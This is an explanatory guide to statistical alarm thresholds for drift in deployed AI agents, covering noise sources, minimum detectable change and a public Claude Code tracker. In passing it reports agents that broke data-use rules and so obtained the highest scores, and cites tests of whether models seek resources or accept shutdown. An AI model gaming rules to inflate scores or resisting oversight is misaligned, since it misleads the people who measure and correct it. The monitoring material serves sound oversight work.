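# Setting alarm thresholds on noisy behavioral metrics for deployed AI agents

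## What does an alarm on an agent's behavior measure, and how can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps, choosing tools and changing files, databases or websites with little human supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 products, each of which had to be autonomous, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own choosing, have write access to a computer, and handle under-specified requests. Many agents used in business are supervised more closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 86 systems in production or pilot use, based on a survey of people who build agents. About two thirds of these agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in. Their jobs included preparing insurance approvals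 for clinicians and helping engineers sort software incidents.

People who run a deployed agent want to know whether it still works as well as it did last month. They can't read every session, so they track behavioral metrics, numbers computed repeatedly from what the agent does. The most obvious is the success rate, the share of sessions in which the agent completed the task. Teams also track how often the agent refuses a request, how often it escalates to a human, and the average rating from a judge, a second language model that scores the agent's outputs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* adds response time and the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the chunks of text a model processes).

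Each metric depends on what the team decides to grade. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends a session by telling the customer the flight is booked. A judge that reads only the conversation may score this as a success, while a check of the reservation database may find no booking. The two metrics would have the same name, but one could change without the other.

### Test tasks and live traffic

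Scores can come from a probe suite, a fixed set of test tasks that the team gives the agent repeatedly. Anthropic advises running a suite continuously once the agent passes nearly all of it, because a falling score then points to something broken. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for teams whose agent depends on somebody else's model. The team first writes down what breakage would be unacceptable. It then sorts the test items by type of risk, runs each item several times, and compares each group's result with a threshold. If the drift is too large, the team changes the prompt, revises the workflow or switches to a fallback.

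Because the tasks stay the same, a lower score can't come from users starting to ask for harder things. The score can still vary by chance, since the same agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next, so each task needs several runs.

Scores can also come from a sample of live traffic, which includes requests nobody thought to put in a test. The right answer is less certain, though, because live sessions usually don't have a correct result written down in advance, as probe tasks do. One insurance agent in the interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues got feedback only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring in production.

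A team that has both probe results and live results for an agent should keep them separate. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on alarms for web services, warns that when engineers add artificial requests to a low-traffic service to get a steadier signal, the successful artificial requests hide any fault that affects only real users. Averaging an agent's probe and live results together would hide faults in the same way.

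### The parts of an alert rule

An alert rule turns a stream of scores into a decision to call somebody. For example, a rule might page the engineer on duty if the success rate over the last day is 78% or lower, against a normal 85%. The metric is the success rate, and the baseline is 85%, the level the team takes as normal. The window is one day, the period over which the team averages the metric before comparing. The threshold is 78%, and the action is the page.

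Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the general form as an alarm time:

τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the scores of successive sessions, W is any statistic computed from them, and b is the threshold, which the team picks to limit false alarms while the system is in its normal state. In the plain rule, W is how far the last day's average falls below 85%, and an alarm goes off when W reaches seven points. More elaborate rules differ only in W. Xie's list of possible actions includes recalibration, a fallback, an audit, human review and switching off one feature. Xie also describes how the question changes in deployment from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" Answering the second question requires a baseline for comparison.

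The baseline has to come from the agent being monitored. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which a failure monitor calibrated on agents running one small open model was used on agents running another, with matched tasks, tools and planted faults. The monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs. It scored 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good runs from bad. After recalibration on the second model, it scored 0.885. Pre-release results are a doubtful baseline for a similar reason, and cloud vendors' guidance, such as AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, is to use a representative period of production data.

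There is little agreed practice beyond that. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were still asking whether anyone had established performance baselines. They listed the lack of baselines, and of thresholds for deviation from them, as a gap in the field, and detecting drift as a barrier.

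### What chance does to a daily score

Take an agent with 200 scored sessions a day and a normal success rate of 85%. On an average day 170 sessions succeed. Few days are exactly average, even if nothing about the agent, its users or the scoring changes, because each session is a small gamble and the wins don't arrive in even batches. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one that is due to chance. For a success rate p measured on n independent sessions it is

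√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 percentage points, which is five sessions. About seven days in ten land within one standard error of 85%, and about 96% of days land within two, between 80% and 90%.

Now suppose Tuesday's score is 82%, meaning six more sessions failed than on an average day. An unchanged agent scores 82% or lower about one day in seven, so this score alone is no reason to think the agent has got worse. It doesn't show that the agent is unchanged either, because an agent whose true rate had slipped to 80% would score 82% or better on more than a quarter of its days. Nobody sees the true rate directly. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point about data streams in general: the observer has only the samples in the window, and a one-off random deviation does not count as drift. Drift here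 means a lasting change in the agent's true behavior, whether sudden or gradual.

Factories have handled this problem for decades with a chart for proportions, described in *PCHART Statement*, a manual page for SAS statistical software. The chart plots the share of defective items in each sample around a baseline, with limits at a multiple of the standard error above and below it. The user's choice of multiple determines which kind of mistake they will make more often.

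### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is one that goes off when the agent's behavior has not changed. A miss is a real change that triggers no alarm. An alarm can also be correct but late, and the detection delay is the time, or the number of sessions, from the change to the alarm.

With the data fixed, a team can reduce false alarms only by accepting more late or missed detections. Suppose the team raises an alarm on any day at 82% or lower. If nothing changes, that produces a false alarm about every seven days. If the true rate drops to 80% and stays there, the rule has a 79% chance of catching the drop on the first day and takes 1.3 days on average. Lowering the threshold to 78% cuts false alarms to about two a year, but the same drop then sets off the alarm on only 26% of days, so the average wait is nearly four days. If the drop lasts only one day, the 78% threshold misses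 it about three times in four.

More data would ease the conflict, since 800 scored sessions a day would halve the standard error. A statistic that makes better use of the same sessions would also help, but there would still be a trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated stream of numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The shift is too small to see in a plot. A detector that accumulates evidence from one observation to the next, with its threshold set at 2, raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change much earlier, but it also set off a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

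Statisticians handle the conflict between late detection and false alarms by limiting one and minimizing the other. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes a good policy as one that minimizes the average loss from late detection while keeping the loss from false alarms under a fixed limit, or the reverse. A formula for the standard error doesn't include these losses, so the team has to supply its own figures for the loss from a day of worse service and from a wasted investigation.

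An alarm can also correctly detect a change that is too small to matter. Google's chapter evaluates alarms by whether the event behind them was significant, meaning that it used up a large part of the service's allowed failures. Its example is a service allowed to fail on 0.1% of requests over a month. A rule that fires whenever ten minutes of traffic reach that rate could fire 144 times a day, every day, while the service still met its monthly target, and every one of those alarms could be statistically correct. The equivalent for an agent is a real fall from 85% to 84.5%, which a large enough sample would detect but few teams would want to be woken for.

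### The shapes of real change

The drop to 80% above is the simplest case, a sudden step. The score moves to a new level on a given day, perhaps because the provider replaced the model, and stays there. Research on concept drift, the machine-learning term for change in the data a model deals with, also starts from this case. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) then distinguishes two slower kinds of change that people often treat as one. In the first, the old and new behavior coexist for a while, as they would if a provider moved a growing share of sessions to a new version. In the second, the behavior changes in steps so small that the change is visible only over a longer period.

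A slow decline of that second kind is hard for a daily rule to detect. If the agent with 200 sessions loses half a percentage point of its true success rate every week, the loss takes five weeks to equal one day's standard error, so the decline isn't apparent on any single day.

Unlike drift, a short burst of failures doesn't last. Suppose a tool the agent depends on breaks for two hours and every session in that time fails. With traffic spread evenly over the day, that is about 17 sessions, enough to lower the day's score to around 78%. The score returns to normal the next day, and the outage lowers the week's average by only one point. But it affects about 17 users, and an alarm based on the day's total goes off only after the fault is over.

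A change may also affect only one kind of task or one group of users. Suppose refund requests make up one session in twenty, and success on them falls from 85% to 35%. The overall score drops by 2.5 points, or one standard error, which looks like normal variation. Google describes the same weakness in alarms that pool several small services, where one service can fail completely without the group's numbers counting as a significant event.

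*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls drift recurrent when an earlier pattern returns after an interval. If an agent got harder requests every Monday, its metric would show a real dip every Monday and a recovery on Tuesday, even though the agent itself had not changed.

Better arithmetic can't show why a score fell. It can fall because the tasks got harder, because the judge that does the scoring changed, or even because the agent improved. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent behaves reliably when it finds its own reasoning unsupported and hands the case to a person instead of inventing an answer, and that this should count as a success. A team that counts every such handover as a failure would get an alarm when its agent became more careful. Before choosing a threshold, a team therefore needs to decide when a lower score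 means a worse agent.

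## How much does a score move when the agent has not changed?

The example agent's standard error of 2.5 points a day assumes that its 200 sessions are independent and that nothing else varies. Real scores usually move more than that. A team can work out how much more with a noise budget, which lists the sources of chance movement and the size of each: the tasks that happen to arrive, the agent's own randomness, the judge's inconsistency, sessions that succeed or fail together, and variation in the servers and tools the agent uses.

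Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the error analysis of other experimental sciences to language-model evaluations, and much later work starts from those formulas. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. Live traffic fits this picture well, since today's 200 sessions are a sample of everything users might ask for. For n independent scores s, the standard error of their average is

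SE = √(Var(s)/n).

This works for a judge's ratings on a five-point scale and for pass/fail scores. When every score is 0 or 1, Var(s) equals p(1 − p), which gives the 2.5 points.

### Hard tasks and bad luck

Miller splits the variance of the scores into two parts. Let x be the agent's long-run success rate on one particular task. For pass-or-fail scores, the split is

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)].

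The first term is the spread in difficulty between tasks. The second is the agent's own randomness, averaged over tasks. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 30%. Its overall success rate is 85%, the first term is 0.0525 and the second is 0.075. A little over half of the variance therefore comes from the agent's randomness on the tasks it completes only half the time.

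A probe suite uses fixed tasks, so only the second term contributes to day-to-day changes in its score. With this mix, the score on a suite of 200 tasks would move by √(0.075/200), or 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for live traffic. Running each task K times divides the remaining variance by K, so four runs per task would reduce the 1.9 points to about 1.

Repeated runs help less when the team wants to know how the agent does on tasks in general, because the score then also depends on which tasks are in the suite. In Miller's example, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two runs per task cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

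Some teams try to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next token. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior being tested. A task the agent solves 60% of the time can become one it always solves, and a task it solves 40% of the time can become one it never solves. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the spread in task difficulty.

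### Comparing the agent with itself

An alarm compares two averages, so the team needs the standard error of a difference. For two separate samples A and B it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which means that two ordinary days of the example agent typically differ by about 3.6 points. If the agent did the same tasks both times, the team can take the difference d task by task:

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n) = √((Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B))/n).

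When the same tasks are hard in both runs, the covariance term is large and removes the effect of their difficulty from the comparison. If tasks are scored pass or fail, d is zero for every task whose result stayed the same. In the 200-task suite above, about 30 tasks would flip between two runs of an unchanged agent, roughly 15 in each direction, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the difference.

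The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a comparison finds with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a test that raises a false positive 5% of the time, it is

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE.

The 1.96 limits false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size. Comparing one run of the suite before and one after can therefore detect a change of 7.7 points. Comparing two days of live traffic can detect a change of 10 points, and comparing a single day with a baseline from many months of data can detect one of about 7. Halving any of these figures takes four times the data. Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 questions, even on the generous assumption that neither model has any randomness.

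### What identical runs of real agents look like

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how random agents are in practice. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works, so no judge added noise. It combined three open models with two scaffolds (the program that gives the model tools and feeds back the results) and ran each combination at two temperature settings. It repeated each of these twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts.

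The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Repeating the same tasks kept the spread down, as expected from the split above. With one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks, and its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Drawing 500 new tasks for each run would have given a standard deviation of about 2.2 points at that success rate.

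Small differences early in a run explain much of this variation. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case, a model wrote the same 93 tokens in both runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the task. Both runs were at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model repeat itself exactly. Every configuration at temperature zero still varied by at least a point, and one agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting.

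One agent solved many tasks on some attempts but not others. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five.

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs a comparison needs. At the median spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole suite per agent (4,500 task attempts), and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent (18,000 attempts). A monitoring team with a long record of the unchanged agent already has the data for one side of the comparison, and would need about half as many runs for the other side, five or 18. Even five runs come to 2,500 attempts, more than twelve days' worth of sessions for the example agent.

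The spread can be even larger when an agent works on one long job and the score measures the quality of the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They tested each result on a million flights the agents had never seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tried three agents on each of two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

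The average scores of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation within a single pairing, 0.0107. Almost none of that variation came from scoring error, which was about 0.0005. When the researchers compared two pairings on the same model using three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28 to 44% of the possible draws. They planned comparisons by rearranging the 2.8 formula to give the number of runs needed on each side, 16 × sd²/gap². By that rule, telling two agents apart on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs each.

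These figures exclude ten of the 312 runs, in which the agent broke the rules on how it could use the data. Those runs included the seven highest scores in the study, and keeping them would have raised the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. A few runs in which the agent behaves differently can therefore make a metric noisier, so a team should read its most extreme sessions before attributing the spread to chance.

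### Sessions that fail together

So far every session has counted as separate evidence. Often it isn't, as when one customer opens five sessions about the same broken invoice and all five fail for the same reason. Miller's correction for such groups, known as clusters, is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)),

where s_ic is the score of session i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall average. The sum multiplies the deviations of every pair of sessions in the same cluster. If they tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With clusters of m sessions each and a correlation of ρ within them, the variance goes up by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the example agent's 200 sessions came from 40 customers with five sessions each, and the correlation were 0.2, the factor would be 1.8 and the daily standard error would rise from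 2.5 to 3.4 points.

The size of this correction depends heavily on the data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was 10% larger. An agent's scores are likely to cluster by customer, request template and incident, and a team can compute the correction for each from its own logs.

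### Small groups and near-perfect scores

The formulas also rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many scores approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this on simulated evaluations where they knew the true success rate. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller samples did worse. Miller's clustered correction also fell short on small samples.

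The choice of formula hardly matters for the example agent's full day. The usual 95% interval around a score of 85% runs from 80.1% to 89.9%, and the Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 79.4% to 89.3%. The choice matters a lot for subgroups. If refund requests make up one session in twenty, there are ten a day, and on many days all ten will succeed. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The usual formula has the same problem with a probe suite that the agent passes almost completely.

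### The judge's share

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that most published standard errors leave out the error introduced by the judge model. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety application, three judge models rated 141 chatbot responses under several wordings of the instructions. Differences connected with the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall score. Variation between repeated ratings by the same judge under the same instructions accounted for less than half a percent.

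More data doesn't fix this. Messing also simulated a comparison of chatbots scored by one judge with one set of instructions. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals contained the right answer only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around that one judge's result.

Messing's correction covers how far the score might have moved had the team picked another judge. That matters a great deal to anyone claiming that an agent succeeds 85% of the time, but it matters less for an alarm, which compares scores over time. If the same judge scored last month's sessions and this week's, and was four points too strict both times, the difference between the two scores is still right. As long as the judge doesn't change, the only error it adds to that difference comes from its inconsistency from one reading to the next.

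In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a language model classifier sorted replies into categories. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. So a team with a consistent classifier gains more precision by adding tasks than by improving the classifier.

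A consistent judge can still miss part of a change. On medical questions, Kaplan's classifier caught only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. If the true share of harmful answers rose by 10 points, the share measured by such a classifier would rise by 7.7 points.

### A test of the measuring instrument

Kaplan's study is also the closest published example of what a monitoring team needs, because it compares a model with altered versions of itself. It used two sets of 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each question. One set tested whether the model would seek resources or influence beyond what its task needed, and the other tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. A third set had 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse.

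Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which the same model answered every question twice, so the two scores should have differed only by chance. Across 40 model versions and settings, the two scores on the first question set typically differed by about 3 points, but in both directions, so the average difference was only 0.6 points. The 95% intervals wrongly showed a change in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. They did so once on one of the other two question sets and never on the other.

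Kaplan then calculated the minimum detectable change for comparisons in which little or nothing had changed. The model Qwen3.5-9B appears twice below because it can either reason step by step before answering or reply directly, and this setting also affects how much drift is detectable in its answers.

| Model and setting | Seeking resources | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
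| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 points | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The first column varies mainly because the models start from different levels. Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its score varies little by chance. With reasoning off, it did so about 85% of the time, the same as the example agent, and Llama did so about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point change in Llama or in Qwen with reasoning off would take between 50 and 140 questions, each with its paraphrases. Adding questions helps more than adding paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Treating those answers as independent would have understated the variance by a factor of up to three.

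These results come from two small open models that answered single chat questions, and Kaplan deliberately produced the drift by training the models on harmful advice. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how noisy a multi-step business agent is. A team can still use the null test on any agent it can run twice.

### Servers, tools and tests that break

Kaplan also found that the unmodified Qwen's score differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. The classifier's handling of odd replies may explain most of this difference. In some replies, Qwen misunderstood the question and took no position, and when Kaplan excluded these, a gap of 2.8 points between two instances shrank to 0.3.

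Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a more direct experiment. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power. At the strictest setting, the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount even for a moment, while the loosest setting had no limit. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same, but the success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting.

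Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the runs that had hit those errors would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

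For a deployed agent, a lasting cut in memory would be a real loss of service, even if the model stayed the same. But conditions that come and go belong in the noise budget. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure the effect. Teams that rent a model from a provider can't keep these conditions constant. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their study, but the provider could still change the servers, the load or the software build at any time.

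Scores can also change because test tasks break. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Some defects appear only after release, when a task depends on outside software that changes. On a team's probe suite, this would look like a sudden drop in the agent's success rate. Maintenance helps. According to Terminal-Bench's notes on version 4.0, the maintainers reset the resource limits using Anthropic's method, repaired 19 tasks, and got fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

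### Adding up the budget

The variances of independent noise sources add, so the total standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. The noise budget below covers one day of the example agent. Its assumptions are illustrative, and a team would replace them with its own measurements.

| Source | Assumption | Typical movement | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
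| Which tasks arrive | The agent always completes 70% of requests and completes the rest half the time | 1.6 points | More sessions, or a fixed probe suite |
| The agent's own randomness | Same mix of requests | 1.8 | More sessions, or more runs per probe task |
| The judge's inconsistency | 1.5% of labels change on a second reading | 0.6 | More sessions, or repeated scoring |
| Sessions that fail together | Five sessions per customer, correlation 0.2 | 2.3 | More customers |
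| Servers and tools | The day's true success rate shifts by 2 points | 2.0 | More days |
| Total | | 3.9 | |

The first three rows combine to 2.5 points, matching the simple formula, which already covers the judge's random errors because it uses the labels as recorded. The formula omits the last two rows, which raise the minimum detectable change for a single day from about 7 points to 11. These two are also harder to reduce. Four times as many sessions from four times as many customers would halve the first four rows but not change the fifth, because all sessions on a given day share the same servers. The total would fall to 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 under the simple formula.

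### A null test for a team's own agent

Before setting any threshold, a team can measure how much its scores vary when the agent has not changed. If it uses a probe suite, it can run the suite ten times in quick succession with the same model version, prompt, tools and judge. The standard deviation of the ten scores estimates the combined randomness of the agent and the judge to within about 25%. The team then does another ten runs spread over different days and hours. If these scores vary clearly more than the first ten, the extra variation probably comes from servers, tools or changes on the provider's side. To measure the judge's randomness alone, the team can score the same batch of stored sessions twice.

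A team can't rerun live traffic, but it can estimate the noise by randomly splitting each day's customers over the last four weeks into two halves and comparing their scores. Server trouble affects both halves alike, so the gap between them reflects only the sessions and the customers. With about 100 independent sessions in each half, the gap would typically be 5 points. If it is regularly nearer 7, sessions from the same customer are succeeding and failing together.

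If independent sessions were the only source of noise, the standard deviation of the 28 daily scores would fall between about 1.9 and 3.2 points 95% of the time. A standard deviation of 3.5 would mean there was another source of variation, with its own standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points, perhaps from clustered customers, weekly patterns or the servers. The agent could also have changed during the four weeks, so the quick repeats on the probe suite are the cleaner test.

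The team should also check its intervals the way Kaplan did. Among 40 comparisons of the unchanged agent with itself, about two of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. Six or more would exclude zero by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many would suggest the intervals are too narrow.

Multiplying the measured standard error by 2.8 gives the smallest change the team can expect to detect. If that change is 11 points and the team wants to detect a drop of five, no threshold on a single day's score will do so reliably without frequent false alarms.

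## Can a fixed drop, such as five points, separate drift from noise?

A team might call someone whenever the success rate drops five points from its normal 85%, to 80% or lower. This rule is simple, but its threshold is the same however many sessions the score came from, and its behavior depends heavily on that number.

### One rule at three sample sizes

Suppose the team knows the 85% success rate exactly and the sessions are independent. With 50 sessions, the standard error is 5 points, so an unchanged agent sets off the alarm in about 16% of checks. With 200 sessions, a five-point drop is two standard errors, and the false alarm rate is 2.4%. With 1,000, it is more than four standard errors, and false alarms almost never happen. The table also gives the chance of an alarm when the true success rate has fallen by three, five or ten points.

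| Sessions per check | Standard error | No change | True drop of 3 | True drop of 5 | True drop of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | 16% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 2.4% | 23% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | under 0.01% | 5% | 50% | over 99.9% |

These figures use a normal approximation. Counting whole sessions instead changes the figures for small samples somewhat. With 50 sessions, the false-alarm rate is 21% if a score of exactly 80% triggers the alarm and 12% if it doesn't.

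When an agent's true average score has dropped by exactly five points, a five-point threshold triggers an alarm in about half of checks, however many sessions there are. More sessions make an alarm more likely for larger drops and less likely for smaller ones. If a team goes from 50 sessions to 1,000, the chance of an alarm for a real three-point decline falls from 36% to 5%. That is an improvement if the team considers three points harmless. But if it chose five points because that seemed a safe margin over the noise, it will usually miss a decline that it has enough data to detect easily.

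The alarm is also stronger evidence of drift when the sample is larger. At 50 sessions, it is about three times as likely after a true five-point drop as after no change, and at 200 sessions it is about 20 times as likely. To keep false alarms at 2.4% of checks, the team would need a threshold 10 points below the baseline for 50 sessions, 5 points for 200 and 2.2 points for 1,000.

Metrics with those sample sizes can easily appear on the same dashboard. If the example agent handles ten refund requests a day at the usual 85% success rate, its daily score on them will be 80% or lower on 46% of days, even though nothing is wrong.

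Both starting assumptions make the rule look better than it is. Using the noise budget's 3.9-point total instead of 2.5 points raises the false-alarm rate at 200 sessions from 2.4% to 10%. An error in the baseline also affects every later comparison until somebody measures the baseline again. If the team took its baseline from a single good day, when the agent scored 87.5%, the alarm would go off at 82.5%. An unchanged agent scores that low on about 16% of days.

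### A public tracker of Claude Code

A public example of the problem appeared in January 2026. MarginLab, which is not affiliated with the model providers, runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that span several files. On its page, quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab says that it aims to detect "statistically significant degradations" and that the tracker always uses the latest release. The tracker therefore measures the product customers get, including changes to the scaffold.

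At the end of the month, the tracker showed a daily pass rate of 50%, eight points below the 58% baseline, but the drop was not significant. The average over the month's 655 runs was about four points below the baseline, and the tracker marked that drop as significant.

The arithmetic supports both verdicts if the baseline is exact. At a pass rate of 58%, the standard error on the day's 50 tasks is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7 points. Significance at the 5% level requires a change of 1.96 standard errors, or 13.7 points, close to the 14 points that the tracker displayed. Chance alone produces a gap of eight points or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. With the month's 655 runs, the standard error is 1.9 points and the threshold is 3.8, so a four-point fall is just significant. A fixed five-point rule would have got both cases wrong, raising an alarm for the day's drop but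 not for the month's.

The 58% baseline is also a measurement, with its own uncertainty. In a Hacker News discussion of the tracker, reproduced on the site frontpage, one commenter objected that the tracker seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two scores. The test should use the standard error of the difference between them, which includes both. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, that standard error is 2.7 points. A drop would then have to exceed 5.4 points to be significant, so a four-point drop would not be (p ≈ 0.14). For a four-point drop to remain significant, the baseline would need more than 5,000 runs, which would take more than three months at 50 tasks a day.

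If the 50 tasks were the same every day, however, the simple formula would overstate the noise, as it does for any fixed probe suite. If differences in difficulty between the tasks made up half of the variance, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points, and the four-point fall would be significant again. Whether the month's fall is significant therefore depends on the size of the baseline sample and on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and you can't tell either from a pass rate alone.

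Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote in the frontpage thread that the team had introduced a problem in the harness (another name for the scaffold) on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) records a separate incident on the 28th, which also affected Claude Code and ended about 20 minutes after the company began investigating. Either could have lowered a daily score, but Thariq gave no figure for the harness problem's effect, and nobody has shown that it caused the fall on the tracker.

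Three bad days are a poor explanation for the whole month's decline. At 50 tasks a day, they account for 150 of the 655 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to fall by more than 17 points to lower the monthly average by four. The daily result was also no evidence that the agent was healthy. If a fault had lowered the pass rate by eight points, the drop would have been statistically significant in a 50-task test on only about one day in five.

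A co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark suggested in the thread that the tracker use 300 tasks and run them five or ten times a day. By the simple formula, that would lower the daily limit to between 1.8 and 2.5 points. MarginLab's maker put the cost of 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150 at API prices, so even five runs of 300 tasks would cost at least $3,000 a day.

The tracker's threshold for a significant change falls as the sample grows. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a news report on a later version, the threshold is 13.8 points with 50 cases, 4.8 with 350 and 2.3 with 1,400. Scaling 13.8 by the square-root rule would give 5.2 and 2.6 for the two larger samples, slightly above the reported thresholds.

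More runs can't fix broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken because their tests either reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. MarginLab curates its subset, so its share may be lower. But if 30% of its tasks failed whatever the agent did, an eight-point drop on the other tasks would lower the overall score by only 5.6 points.

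### An index with an alarm at 0.75

Some proposals combine many metrics into one score and set a fixed threshold for it. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) defines an Agent Stability Index for multi-agent systems. The index averages twelve measures, including how similar the outputs are for equivalent inputs, how often the agents choose each tool, how many messages a handover takes and how often a human steps in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

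A baseline of 20 interactions is very noisy. If the index were a plain success rate of 85%, the baseline would have a standard error of 8 points, and the difference between it and a window of 50 would have a standard error of 9.4 points. The index averages twelve measures, which may cancel some of the noise, but only a null test would show how much.

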